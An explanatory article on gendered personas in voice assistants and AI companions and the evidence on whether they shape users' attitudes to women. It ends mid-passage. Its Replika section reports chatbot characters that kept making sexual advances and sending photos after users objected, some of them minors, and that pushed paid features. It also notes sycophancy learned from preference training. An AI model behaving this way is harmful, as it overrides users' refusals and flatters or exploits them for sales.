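# Gendered personas in AI assistants and companions, and their effects on users' attitudes to women

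## What is a gendered AI persona, and which attitudes are at issue?

An AI persona is the character an AI system presents to users through its name, voice, picture, way of speaking and instructions. The persona is gendered when those cues suggest a woman or a man. Many people first met a gendered persona in a voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, which people speak to for help with everyday tasks. Companies long sold these assistants with a woman's voice. Newer gendered personas appear in AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Romantic companions are called "AI girlfriends" and "AI boyfriends".

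In a 2019 report, UNESCO criticised the meek replies of female-voiced assistants. Since then, people have worried that users who grow used to a compliant artificial woman will expect compliance from real women, and resent them when they refuse. The worry is strongest about men who are lonely or who feel that women have wronged them. It is plausible, but it combines several claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

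### The parts of a persona

The developer of a hypothetical AI companion called Hannah starts with the easy parts: a woman's name, the pronouns "she" and "her", and a generated portrait of a woman in her twenties. The voice takes more engineering. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) puts the average pitch of men's speaking voices at 100 to 120 hertz and of women's at 200 to 220, with an ambiguous band at roughly 145 to 165. Pitch alone does not determine whether a voice sounds female. The resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, are also some 15 to 20 per cent higher in women's voices, so the developer raises both pitch and formants.

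Listeners do not always perceive the gender a developer intended. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study in which 20 per cent of participants called Alexa neutral or "different", despite its female name, voice and backstory. *Alexa, Google, Siri* cites research in which people assign a gender to ambiguous voices. Careful experimenters therefore ask participants which gender they perceived.

Most of Hannah's character comes from a text, perhaps a few hundred words long, that the user may never see. It might describe Hannah as a 24-year-old who works in a bookshop, adores the user, hates arguments and apologises quickly. The software gives this text to the language model along with the conversation, and the model writes each reply to fit it. The app also stores notes about the user, such as his job or a quarrel with his sister, and gives them to the model later, so that the character appears to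 know him. Some rules on refusal come from the company that trained the model, and others come from the app's developer or the character text. These rules determine whether Hannah will write a sexual scene, and whether the character ever turns down a request, contradicts the user or ends a conversation after abuse.

Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built seventeen characters on one model, with the same tools, memory settings and chat interface, and varied only the written description of each character. The characters differed sharply in tone and humour but much less in the advice they gave. When a user complained that a colleague kept taking credit for his work, a sceptical character and an earnest one both recommended a calm, direct talk and suggested nearly the same wording, though the sceptical one also advised keeping evidence.

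That comparison of advice used only two prompts, but its distinction between style and stance matters here. Style is how a character sounds, and stance is what it recommends, disputes or refuses. A soft-spoken character can still tell the user that he is wrong. Calling Hannah obedient is a claim about stance. To test it, a researcher has to seek approval for a bad plan, flatter her and insist, then compare her reply with the one she gives to the same question without pressure.

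### Female, obedient and available

The Hannah persona presents as female, with a woman's name, face and voice. It is obedient, in that it complies, apologises and agrees, and rarely refuses. It is also romantically available, meaning that it accepts or starts a romance with any user, without the user having to earn it.

These features are technically independent. A developer could make a male character just as obedient, a female assistant that argues, or a romantic character that sometimes says no. But the features often occur together, so a study that compares Hannah with a plain chatbot cannot show which of them caused an effect. Suppose men became more hostile to women after a month with Hannah. The cause might be the woman's voice, a month without hearing a refusal, or the effortless romance. Each would need a different remedy, and offering a new choice of voices would not address the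 last two.

An experiment can isolate the effect of one feature by changing it and holding everything else constant. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025) varied only whether a manager was described as human or AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender. Its 556 participants worked in teams of three under a manager who supposedly picked the best player for a bonus, though the pick was random. An experiment can also vary submissiveness without assigning a gender. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) used a handful of cues to give computers dominant or submissive personalities and tested them on 48 people. *Gender and Style Effects in Voice Assistants* (Polatoğlu, 2019), a master's thesis, varied both gender and style, pairing male and female voices each with assertive and affiliative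 (friendly, bond-seeking) styles for 93 adults.

Crossing the features matters because one may have an effect only in combination with another. Obedience, for example, might be harmful in a female character but not in a male one. Testing all three features requires eight versions of Hannah, one for each combination. Psychologists measure the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, call this effect size d, and usually consider 0.2 small. Detecting an effect that small with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, takes about 390 people in each group, or about 790 in all. The same 790 people can be used to test all three features, since half of them meet a female character, half an obedient one and half an available one. But detecting that obedience has an effect 0.2 larger in female characters than in male ones takes four times as many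 people, around 3,100.

With a language model, unlike a recorded voice, changing "Hannah" to "Daniel" in the character text may also change what the character says. Brennan and Cheong cite work in which giving a model a gender shifted its judgments. They propose varying only the gender cue and scoring the resulting behaviour before any human takes part. Without that check, an experimenter may accidentally make one character more deferential and still think the two differ only in gender.

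### Measuring attitudes to women

Mooshammer and Etzrodt distinguish three things that people conflate in everyday talk about sexism. A stereotype is a generalisation about a group, prejudice is an attitude towards its members, and discrimination is behaviour that excludes or suppresses them. The worry about Hannah mainly concerns prejudice, and the standard account of prejudice against women divides it into two kinds.

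Hostile sexism consists of openly antagonistic beliefs about women. Rollero and colleagues describe it as an adversarial view in which women seek to control men and take over their power. Benevolent sexism sounds kind but casts women as weak and in need of men's protection. The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske trace both to the same concerns about power, the differences between the sexes, and sexuality. Their *Hostile and benevolent sexism* pairs a protective attitude with a domineering one, idealisation with contempt, and the desire for intimacy with sexual hostility. A man can hold both kinds of belief, admiring women who keep to traditional roles and resenting those who do not.

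The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory is the standard questionnaire for measuring hostile and benevolent sexism, with 11 statements for each. One hostile item, paraphrased, is that women overstate the difficulties they face at work. A benevolent one is that men should cherish and protect women. *Towards Gender Harmony Dataset* used six of the items in 62 countries, and respondents rated each from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers average the answers into a hostile score and a benevolent score, after reversing the scoring of a few items. On the list from UC San Diego, for example, agreeing that feminists make reasonable demands lowers the hostile score.

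Glick and Fiske tested the questionnaire in 1996 in six studies with 2,250 respondents. Respondents with higher hostile scores tended to have more negative attitudes to women and more negative stereotypes of them. The hostile and benevolent scores overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.37 in *Men's Gender Norms and Gender-Hierarchy-Legitimizing Ideologies*. Participants in that study filled in the inventory after an experimental treatment, as they would in a test of Hannah.

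It also has limits. Respondents can see what the items are about and tone down their answers. *Evaluation of ambivalent sexism in Colombia* notes that the two-part structure has not always fitted the data and that researchers have not validated every translation. More important for this subject, many of the hostile items concern feminists, workplaces and complaints of discrimination. A man might come to expect that a girlfriend will never refuse him and still give the same answers, so a study of companions also needs questions about relationships.

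The implicit association test does without such questions. It is a reaction-time task that measures how readily a person links two ideas, such as men and brilliance. The participant sorts words with two keys as fast as possible. In one round, male names and words for brilliance share the left key, while female names and unrelated words share the right. In another round, brilliance shares a key with female names. On a single trial the word "genius" appears and the computer records the milliseconds until the correct keypress. The usual score is

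D = (average time when brilliance is paired with women − average time when it is paired with men) ÷ standard deviation of that person's times.

A positive D means the person links brilliance more readily with men than with women. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) used such a test in an experiment with short texts that stated or countered stereotypes of women. One might test a chatbot in a similar way.

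The test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but its results are harder to interpret. A person may have absorbed an association from their culture and still reject it. Scores also vary when the same person repeats the test, so they are better for comparing groups than for judging individuals. And associating men with brilliance is a stereotype, which is different from hostility to women. Stated and implicit measures can also disagree. IUPUI's *Alexa, Siri, Cortana* describes a study of synthetic voices in which men and women both said they preferred female voices, but on the implicit measure only the women did, while the men showed no preference.

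### Do people respond to computers socially?

The idea that people's conduct towards software is related to their conduct towards women relies on a 1990s theory called Computers Are Social Actors. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford argued that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they use with each other. For most of human history only living beings, and mostly humans, talked or gave praise, so a machine that does either sets off the same quick reactions as a person would, even in people who know it is a machine.

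Nass, Moon and Green (1997) applied the idea to gender with 40 participants. A computer with a recorded male or female voice tutored them on technology and on love and relationships. Another computer voice, also male or female, then praised the tutor. Voice was the only gender cue. Participants found the praise more convincing in a male voice, and they rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about relationships and less informative about technology. Afterwards, they all said the idea of stereotyping a computer was ludicrous. The experiment measured judgments of computers and did not test whether participants thought differently about women afterwards.

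Evidence for the wider theory has since been mixed. Its founding experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. Participants rated a computer tutor higher when they entered the rating on the same computer (an average of 5.6) than when they used an identical one in the next room (4.5), with ten people in each group. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) followed the original scripts with 132 participants and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people become familiar with it, though she allows that participants may have assumed the two machines shared data and been polite to both.

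*Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024) updated the 1997 experiment with an app, commercial synthetic voices and 85 students. The voice's gender made no significant difference to what students remembered or to how competent, knowledgeable, likeable or helpful they found the tutor, though the helpfulness ratings leaned slightly towards the old stereotype. Students rated Spanish-accented voices lower on everything but likeability, so they were still judging the machine socially. The design differed from the original in several ways (the facts also appeared on screen as text, and no second computer praised the tutor). Gender norms may also have changed, or the effect may be smaller than the original study of 40 people suggested. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

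In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners who performed equally well. People trusted and adapted to both about equally, with behavioural differences of 0.02 standard deviations or less. But they acted less generously and helpfully towards the artificial partners, by 0.65 standard deviations, and less morally, by 0.38. *One size fits all?* also found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans. Rudeness to a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to manners elsewhere, because people already think they owe machines less.

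So the strong version of the theory, in which everyone responds socially to any computer, looks wrong, but a conditional version survives. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of an earlier study, a human-sounding style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, although the effects were generally smaller. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) asks instead which configurations turn a computer into a social actor. Hannah, with a face, a voice and a memory, is much more likely to be one than a plain desktop machine. But as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, the classic experiments typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, so their results don't directly show how months with a personalised companion will affect users.

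### Four claims

The worry about Hannah contains four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that people apply gender stereotypes to machines. An experimenter can test this by giving identical behaviour a male or a female label and comparing how participants judge or treat the machine. A positive result shows that people bring their existing ideas about women to the software, but not whether the software changes those ideas.

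Another possibility is selection, in which men who are already hostile to women choose obedient female characters. To test this, researchers must measure attitudes before people choose a character, then either offer them several or follow them until they pick one. A survey of existing users is weaker because it can't show whether the hostility came before the choice. It also needs a comparison group, since high hostility scores among Hannah's users would be weak evidence of selection if similar men who use no companion scored just as high.

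Influence is the claim that using the character changes users' attitudes to women. The best test is to assign people at random to Hannah or to a version that differs in one feature, and to measure those attitudes before, after and again some weeks later. Carry-over means that a habit or belief formed with an AI system later shows in dealings with people, so testing for it also requires a record of those dealings. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, call for controlled experiments alongside long-term studies that check whether aggression towards assistants later reaches real people. If the claim is about lonely or aggrieved men, the study must show a larger effect in them than in other users, which again multiplies the number of participants needed.

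A correlation between companion use and hostility can't show whether resentful men seek out Hannah (selection), using Hannah makes men more resentful (influence), or both. Repeated surveys can help establish which came first, but a painful break-up between two surveys could lead a man both to start using the app and to become bitter, and the results would look much the same as if one had caused the other.

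The remaining claim is that such characters are wrong whatever their effects. Attitude scores cannot prove or refute this claim, which needs a moral argument. One such argument is that a company expresses contempt for women when it designs a female character to put up with abuse. Lima and Morisseau note that an assistant's reactions reflect what its makers consider acceptable. The facts relevant to the claim are about the product: what the character does when a user insults it, who wrote it that way, and whether the male characters on the same app behave differently.

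## Why did voice assistants speak as women, and what changed after the criticism?

Apple launched Siri in 2011, and Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant had followed by 2016. In the United States, all four started with a female-sounding default voice, according to Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*. The companies have given several reasons for this, some more convincing than others.

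### The makers' reasons

Amazon and Microsoft said customers liked women's voices. Miriam Daniel, an Amazon vice president, said in WomenLoveTech's *Vice President of Alexa And Echo Devices Miriam Daniel Explains Why Alexa* that testers had called Alexa's voice helpful, resourceful, kind and compassionate. She added that Amazon wanted Alexa to be a friend, companion, colleague and family member, so it looked for a voice that was "warm and inviting". A Microsoft spokeswoman quoted in Blakemore's *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (2024) called a female voice "the stronger choice" for a helpful, supportive and trustworthy assistant. These statements include no figures.

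Google product manager Brant Ward said in Business Insider's *A UN study suggested it's sexist for voice assistants like Siri* that the company had wanted a male voice from the start, but that speech software worked better with female ones. Early systems reproduced a limited range of frequencies, and higher voices were easier to understand within it. Ward also said the software had become "more tuned to female voices" over time, which means earlier choices of women's voices had made later ones easier. These technical reasons can't be the whole explanation, because in 2019 Google Assistant still spoke Italian and Korean only in a man's voice. Siri's British voice was male too, as Lai-Tze Fan notes in *Reverse Engineering the Gendered Design of Amazon's Alexa* (2023).

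The claim about customers is easier to test. In *U.S. Consumers Do Express a Preference for Female Gendered Voice Assistants* (2019), the trade site Voicebot and two partners asked 240 people to rate four voices from 1 to 5: a man's, a woman's and a synthetic version of each. Both men and women preferred the synthetic female voice to the synthetic male one. It scored 12.5 per cent higher, but that was only about a quarter of a point, while the human voices beat the synthetic ones by at least 1.4 points. The human male voice scored slightly higher than the human female one, though the difference was within the margin of error. The study used only one voice of each type, so participants may have disliked that particular synthetic male voice rather than synthetic male voices in general. They were also Americans, who were used to female assistants, and this may have influenced their ratings.

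Other research is mixed. Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a study in which both sexes preferred male synthetic voices and found them more persuasive. *Alexa, Google, Siri* cites a survey in which most people said they preferred a robotic or gender-neutral voice to a recognisably male or female one. In the study that IUPUI describes, both sexes called female synthetic voices "warmer", but the men preferred them only when asked outright. So some customers probably prefer women's voices, but the preference seems small and depends on the recording and how researchers ask.

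The appeal may come partly from combining a woman's voice with a compliant manner. Moradbakhti and colleagues showed 282 people a video of an AI finance coach with a male or female voice and either high or low agency, meaning how far it acted on its own initiative. Men felt more in control with the low-agency female coach than with the high-agency female coach, and feeling more in control was associated with a greater intention to use the coach. Women showed no such difference. The participants only watched a video about banking, and people don't always act on their intentions. Still, the result gives companies a commercial reason to make female assistants deferential, at least if their customers are men.

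Companies also want customers to become attached to their products. *Hey Siri, I Love You* (2022), by Ashley Martin and Malia Mason, combines five studies of whether giving a product a gender helps. Staloch (2022) describes the studies in *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology*. The first, an analysis of 9,767 Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners, found that reviewers who called theirs "he" or "she" used more affectionate language. The other four studies had 1,013 participants in total. In one, owners of robot vacuums rated their feelings towards them on a scale from indifference to love. In another, participants considered voice assistants with and without a gender. A third presented a self-driving car as female (Iris), male (Jasper) or genderless (Miuu).

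People saw the gendered products as more human and felt more attached to them. They also said they would be less likely to buy a genderless voice assistant than a male or female one (Reese, 2023, *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?*). The reviews can't show whether the gender or the attachment came first, since someone who is already fond of a vacuum cleaner may start to call it "she". The car study avoids that problem because the researchers assigned the gender themselves. According to Columbia Business School's press release on the research, *Hey Siri, I Love You*, gender also predicted attachment better than the age or race that people ascribed to a device.

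These findings explain why a company would give a product a gender, but not why it would choose a female one, because the male versions had the same advantage. The stereotypes may explain that choice. Participants said male assistants "got things done" and described female ones as "helpful", which suits a product companies sell as a helper. Martin and Mason argue that companies get most of the benefit of gendered products, while the stereotypes harm society as a whole. Leaving gender out may not solve this, since people assigned a gender even to Miuu.

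### The case made by UNESCO and EQUALS

UNESCO and the EQUALS Skills Coalition, which works to close the digital skills gap between women and men, published *I'd Blush if I Could* in May 2019. The title comes from the reply Siri used to give when a user called it a bitch. Most of the report concerns education, but one of its two essays argues that voice assistants "projected as young women" spread harmful ideas about women.

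The report criticizes companies for giving assistants a woman's voice by default and writing servile lines for them, including playful answers to sexual insults. It blames this on overwhelmingly male engineering teams, and argues that people who spend their days giving orders to a female voice will come to expect the same service from women.

The report based its description of the products on observation. Anyone can check a default voice, and the journalist Leah Fessler had recorded the assistants' replies to sexual harassment for Quartz in February 2017. The report's workforce figures, given in SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality*, put women at 12 per cent of AI researchers and 6 per cent of software developers. The report also said that at least 5 per cent of interactions with assistants are "unambiguously sexually explicit". That figure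 came from Robin Labs, a company that develops assistants, according to The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias*. It does not distinguish abuse from curiosity or jokes, and without a comparison between female and male voices, it can't show that female voices attract more sexual talk.

Few women worked in AI and the assistants' scripts were servile, but it is only an inference that the first caused the second. To test this, researchers would have to compare scripts written by different teams or learn how the companies approved them. Daniel told WomenLoveTech that a "big army" of women at Amazon worked on Alexa and its personality. If so, hiring women was not enough to prevent the replies that UNESCO criticised.

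The claim that voice assistants influence users, and that this influence carries over to their attitudes to women, is also an inference, and it is the one that matters most here. Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director for gender equality, said that the assistants' "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices". As quoted in the NZ Herald, the report predicted that the more people equate women with assistants, the more they will see real women as assistants and penalise those who don't behave that way. It also cited the scholar Safiya Noble, who called the commands people give to assistants "powerful socialization tools", especially for children. These claims may all be true, but a list of default voices and scripted replies can't show how assistants affect users, who might equally learn that only machines take orders.

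The report recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default, look into a neutral "machine gender" and program assistants to discourage gendered insults. Companies could accept the last recommendation even if the prediction about users were wrong, because they did not want their product to respond to abuse with thanks.

### Names, voices and scripts

Companies often responded to such criticism by saying that their assistants had no gender. When asked about its gender in 2021, Alexa replied that as an AI it did not have one, while Siri compared itself to cacti. Apple told developers not to call Siri "she" or "he". Amazon wrote in its branding guidelines that Alexa had no gender identity, but also that "she has a persona".

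In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues compared these claims with how people talk about the products. They collected 39,123 reviews and forum posts and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant. People called Siri "she" or "her" in 81 per cent of cases and Alexa in 70 to 77 per cent, depending on the source. For Google Assistant the figure was 37 per cent in app reviews and 11 per cent on Reddit, where most people wrote "it".

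The researchers then looked for gender in the assistants' wording. They asked all three the same 100 questions, such as "Do you have kids?", and compared the words in the answers with lists of male and female words. They used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways are close together. The answers were almost exactly as close to the female words as to the male ones. The largest difference, for Google Assistant, was 0.0098 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the answers were short and contained few words that could have revealed a gender. In a second comparison, the answers resembled the lines of female film characters slightly more than those of male ones. For Siri, the similarity scores were 0.80 and 0.77.

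The names Alexa and Siri may have mattered more than the assistants' wording, which probably wasn't what made users think of them as women. Google Assistant also had a female default voice, and two annotators judged that 47 per cent of its answers suggested a living being, compared with 22 per cent for Alexa and 12 per cent for Siri. Yet people called Google Assistant "it" more often than the other two, and it was the only one without a woman's name. Three products that also differ in other ways are too few to settle the point, but the result suggests that a company can't make an assistant neutral just by having it deny that it has a gender.

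A script can be sexist without sounding feminine, however. Fan examined this in Alexa's "skills", add-on programs that numbered over 100,000 by mid-2022. One skill from an outside developer, "My Wife", promised husbands the answers they had always wanted from their wives. When Fan asked it whether she could spend the couple's life savings, it told her to go for it. It also gave her permission to cheat. Another skill, "Happy Wife", advised husbands to give their wives "money to play with". It had 11,783 customer reviews, and many recent reviewers complained about its sexism.

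Amazon didn't write either skill, but it approved both under rules that prohibit derogatory content about any group. Fan chose skills that illustrated her argument, so her study shows what Amazon allowed, but not how common such skills were or how many people used them. "My Wife" is still a clear case of obedience in the sense that matters for Hannah. Its replies would be just as submissive in a man's voice, though the joke depends on the user imagining a woman.

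### What the companies changed

The replies to abuse changed first. In July 2020 Brookings repeated Fessler's 2017 test with the same phrases and found that all four companies had rewritten their scripts.

| Assistant | Reply to "You're a bitch", 2017 | Same insult, 2020 | Reply to "You're pretty", 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could", among others | "I won't respond to that" | "OK. Is there something I can help you with?" |
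| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" | "Moving on" | "Beauty is in the photoreceptors of the beholder" |
| Alexa | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | A dismissive noise | "Thanks" |
| Google Assistant | "My apologies, I don't understand" | "Please don't talk to me that way" | "Thanks" |

The assistants no longer answered insults with thanks or apologies, but only Google Assistant told the user to stop. The others refused to engage or changed the subject, which falls short of UNESCO's advice to discourage abuse. Even Google Assistant ran a web search when the testers asked it for sex. The test used six phrases and recorded only the assistants' replies, so it doesn't show whether users became less abusive. Fan examined Alexa's code in 2022 and still found scripted replies that enabled flirting and verbal abuse, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is Alexa sexist?*.

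Some of these changes came before UNESCO's report and so can't be credited to it. Amazon, citing customer feedback, gave Alexa a "disengagement mode" for sexually explicit questions in spring 2017 (MacDailyNews, *Apple under fire for Siri's responses to sexual harassment*, 2017), shortly after Fessler's test. Apple replaced Siri's blushing line with "I don't know how to respond to that" in April 2019, a month before the report appeared. UNESCO acknowledged the change in the report but still considered Siri submissive.

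Default voices changed more slowly. By 2020 Google was assigning a voice at random and labelling its voices with colours such as red and orange. Siri offered male and female voices in 34 of its 41 language settings, but the default was female in about 27 of those, including American English. Cortana had gained a male voice but kept its female default. The only voice that worked for all of Alexa's functions was female, although customers could buy celebrity voices, some of them male, for some functions.

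In March 2021 Apple announced that new users would choose Siri's voice during set-up instead of getting a default. *Alexa, Google, Siri* connects the decision with UNESCO's recommendation. Apple later added a gender-neutral voice, recorded by a member of the LGBTQ+ community, and stopped labelling its voices male and female.

If most people choose the kind of voice they are used to, Apple's approach of letting users choose could leave most Siri users with a woman's voice, whereas Google's random assignment would not unless many users switched. Abercrombie and colleagues found no figures on how many people select a male voice where they can. Fan told the University of Waterloo that male voices have been less popular. Google's approach could also provide a much better test of preference than a panel of 240 people, because the company could compare how many new users switch away from each randomly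 assigned voice.

By 2026 many people were talking to newer assistants built on large language models. ChatGPT users can choose from feminine, masculine and in-between voices with fairly neutral names, such as Ember, Sol and Juniper, according to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default*. Google recorded a variety of actors for Gemini and used a new voice technology based on language models, Fast Company Middle East reports. Yet in January 2026 the University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine, and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* still described assistants as "almost always" female by default. That description fits the history of Siri and Alexa better than it fits a product whose users pick a voice from a list.

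Offering more voices does not rule out stereotypes either. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined sexualised English-speaking voices on a popular commercial platform. Listeners reacted differently to the male and female voices, and the researchers concluded that the voices followed a clichéd, heterosexual idea of what sounds attractive. On such a platform, how developers design each voice and the character that goes with it matters more than which voice is the default.

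## How are companion characters built, and are only the female ones obedient?

Apple's writers scripted one Siri for everybody, but users of companion apps help create their own characters. They pick the gender, face and name, and often write some of the description. The company decides how the underlying model behaves and which features cost extra. A character may give in to everything because of what the user asked for, what the company wrote or how the model was trained, and only some of these causes depend on whether the character is a woman.

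### From the menu to the reply

Companion apps differ in how much of a character the user can change. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) use Henry Shevlin's distinction between "open" personas, whose traits the user can change, and "defined" personas, whose personality and appearance are fixed. Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017, offers open personas. Ani, an anime-style young woman that xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025, is a defined persona. Character.AI falls in between because its users write and publish characters, which are open to their authors but largely fixed for everyone else.

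Reilama's master's thesis in gender studies, *Me, My AI Boyfriend, and I* (2024), describes how two companion apps worked in spring 2024. On Replika, users could make a female, male or non-binary character and buy it clothes, hairstyles and eye colours with points earned by logging in on consecutive days. The free version offered only friendship, but paying users could change the relationship to romantic partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. On Nomi, a smaller rival, romance was free, and paying users got more companions and longer messages. Nomi users chose a photorealistic face from a gallery and could then write their own description of the character's history, desires and boundaries. Users therefore largely decided whether the character had any boundaries beyond those set by the company.

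The app writes these choices into the hidden character text, and the company adds rules and ready-made replies, which users can sometimes notice. When Reilama mentioned transgender people to three different Replika characters, all three gave nearly the same statement of support, which suggests Luka had written it in advance.

Before a model plays any character, it usually learns to continue text by processing an enormous collection of writing, and then its developers adjust it to produce replies that people rate highly. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so this second stage can make a model sycophantic. It typically takes place before a user chooses a character's gender, so the same sycophancy can appear in Hannah and in a male character called Daniel.

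Companion companies can also adjust a model using their customers' ratings. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) reports that Replika moved from OpenAI's GPT-2 to its GPT-3 in 2020, and by August 2021 to Luka's own version of GPT-2, which the company had adjusted using feedback from users. Users can vote replies up or down. If many of the votes come from young men, as Namvarpour and colleagues suspect, the model's replies to everyone may reflect young men's preferences.

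Users can also control a character by editing the memories that apps store. Reilama did this because she disliked how young her companions said they were. She felt guilty, although she knew she was changing a setting.

Payment affects the character's behaviour too. Reilama's Replika boyfriend, Xander, began as a friend on the free plan and often hinted that he wanted more, which she attributes to romance being a paid feature. Muldoon and Parke describe companions that sent users locked voice messages, with a note that recording one felt "a bit intimate". They also cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three US cents from subscriptions per hour of use. With so little income per hour, a company has good reason to keep people talking and to sell them extras, and a character that flatters users and seems to miss them may do both.

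### A girlfriend with a mind of her own

The men in one early Replika forum wanted more than a character that did exactly as they said. Depounti, Saukko and Natale (2022), in *Ideal technologies, ideal women*, analysed 110 popular posts, with about 25 comments each, from a Reddit group of some 30,000 members. The posts date from January to May 2021, when the girlfriend function was new, and the contributors were mostly men.

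These men talked constantly about "training" their Replikas. They wanted a girlfriend who would learn their preferences, share their interests and be both caring and sexually eager. But they complained when she sounded scripted, and admired her when she was witty or sarcastic, or used a word they had not taught her. Luka sold personality traits such as "caring", "sassy" and "shy", but some users thought that buying one defeated the purpose, because they wanted the personality to develop through their conversations.

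Depounti and colleagues compare this ideal to the "cool girl", a woman who likes whatever men like, apparently by choice. Luka offered interests such as manga and football that users could give their bots. The appeal is agreement that doesn't look forced. Constant agreement soon reminds the user that the character is software, but if it teases him before agreeing, he can feel chosen. Teasing is therefore poor evidence that a companion is independent.

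Some users preferred a cute, needy character to a sassy one, and felt guilty when they left her alone for too long. Others said that their Replikas manipulated them with sex, and some compared a bot's rudeness to rejections by real women. A later section covers resentful users. Depounti and colleagues argue that both the wish for control and the fear of manipulation repeat old ideas about women and machines.

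The study is good evidence of what this group praised and complained about. However, popular posts over-represent opinions that other members like, and the researchers did not measure anyone's attitudes to women or follow users over time. They also had no matching forum for AI boyfriends, so they couldn't tell which of these wishes were about women rather than companions in general. The men also had less control than the word "training" implies, because in computer science it means adjusting the model itself, and Replika users had little or no access to anything behind the app's interface.

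### Characters that ignored a refusal

Replika was the opposite of obedient towards some other users, who complained that it sexually harassed them. Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the app from the Google Play Store, written between 2017 and 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to pick out the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers kept 800.

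In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described sexual behaviour that continued despite their objections. In 106, the character sent or asked for unwanted photos. Another 85 described safety features that failed. Users typed "stop", voted replies down or selected a non-romantic relationship, but the advances continued. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid such advances. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. Many reviews (317) were too short to show what had happened.

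The 800 complaints make up 2.3 per cent of the negative reviews, but that is not the share of users whom Replika harassed, because most users never write a review and those who welcomed the advances had no reason to complain. The count may also be too low, since the researchers left out the longest reviews and did not systematically check the ones that GPT-3.5 had not flagged.

These reviews show that a character can be romantically available without being obedient. Replika made sexual advances to users who had asked for a friend, and continued after they refused. Namvarpour and colleagues partly attribute this to the business model. In 93 reviews, users complained that the character made a romantic or sexual advance and the app then asked for money. One user received an offer to view blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message. These advances served the company's sales, and perhaps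 the tastes of other customers, against the wishes of the person in the conversation.

The timing supports this explanation. In September 2022 Replika characters began to send selfies, and at first only female characters could send erotic ones. Male characters could send them from December, when harassment complaints peaked at 2.97 per cent of all reviews. The press covered the story only afterwards, so news coverage can't explain the peak. Italy's data protection authority then barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, Luka restricted erotic role-play, and complaints fell sharply.

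The reviewers' gender is unknown, but they call the characters both "he" and "she", so male characters did this too. The study can't show whether female characters did it more often, or how users who wanted a romance saw it. Many of those users may have taken it for enthusiasm.

### Do "wives" give in more than "husbands"?

Muldoon and Parke argue that companion companies use gender and race to make their products more appealing. They describe the typical AI girlfriend as an updated "smart wife", Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy's term for technology that does a traditional wife's work. In their account, she is nurturing, always available and averse to conflict, and users can pay for more intimacy without owing her anything. Like UNESCO, they worry about effects beyond the technology itself, in this case on what users expect of human partners.

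Muldoon and Parke make a similar argument about race. Replika's Play Store page shows a wide range of skin tones, faces and hairstyles, which the company could present as inclusive. They see ethnicity as one more feature for sale, because the user gets a partner who looks different but never brings up anything uncomfortable about race. They argue that Asian-looking companions draw on an old stereotype of Asian people as technically skilled, unemotional and docile.

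Their article is theoretical. It uses advertisements, product pages and earlier research to show that these images exist and how they might make companions more attractive. It does not compare how female and male characters behave, or how Asian and white ones do. For evidence on behaviour, they rely on other studies, citing two for the claim that female personas were more submissive and male ones angrier. The results of one, *AI Will Always Love You* (Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025), support the claim about anger, at least in one model, but not the claim about submission.

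Grogan and colleagues tested five versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, released in 2023 and 2024. They told each model to play the user's wife, girlfriend, husband, boyfriend or partner, and in some tests they also gave the user a role. They then compared the answers with those the same model gave when no roles were assigned.

The first experiment adapted the implicit association test. A language model has no meaningful reaction time, so the researchers gave it two names, such as Eric and Dianne, and asked it to match each word on a list to one of them. Some words suggested power ("command", "confident") and others weakness ("timid", "submissive"). The score was

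bias = (share of Dianne's words that are weak) + (share of Eric's words that are powerful) − 1.

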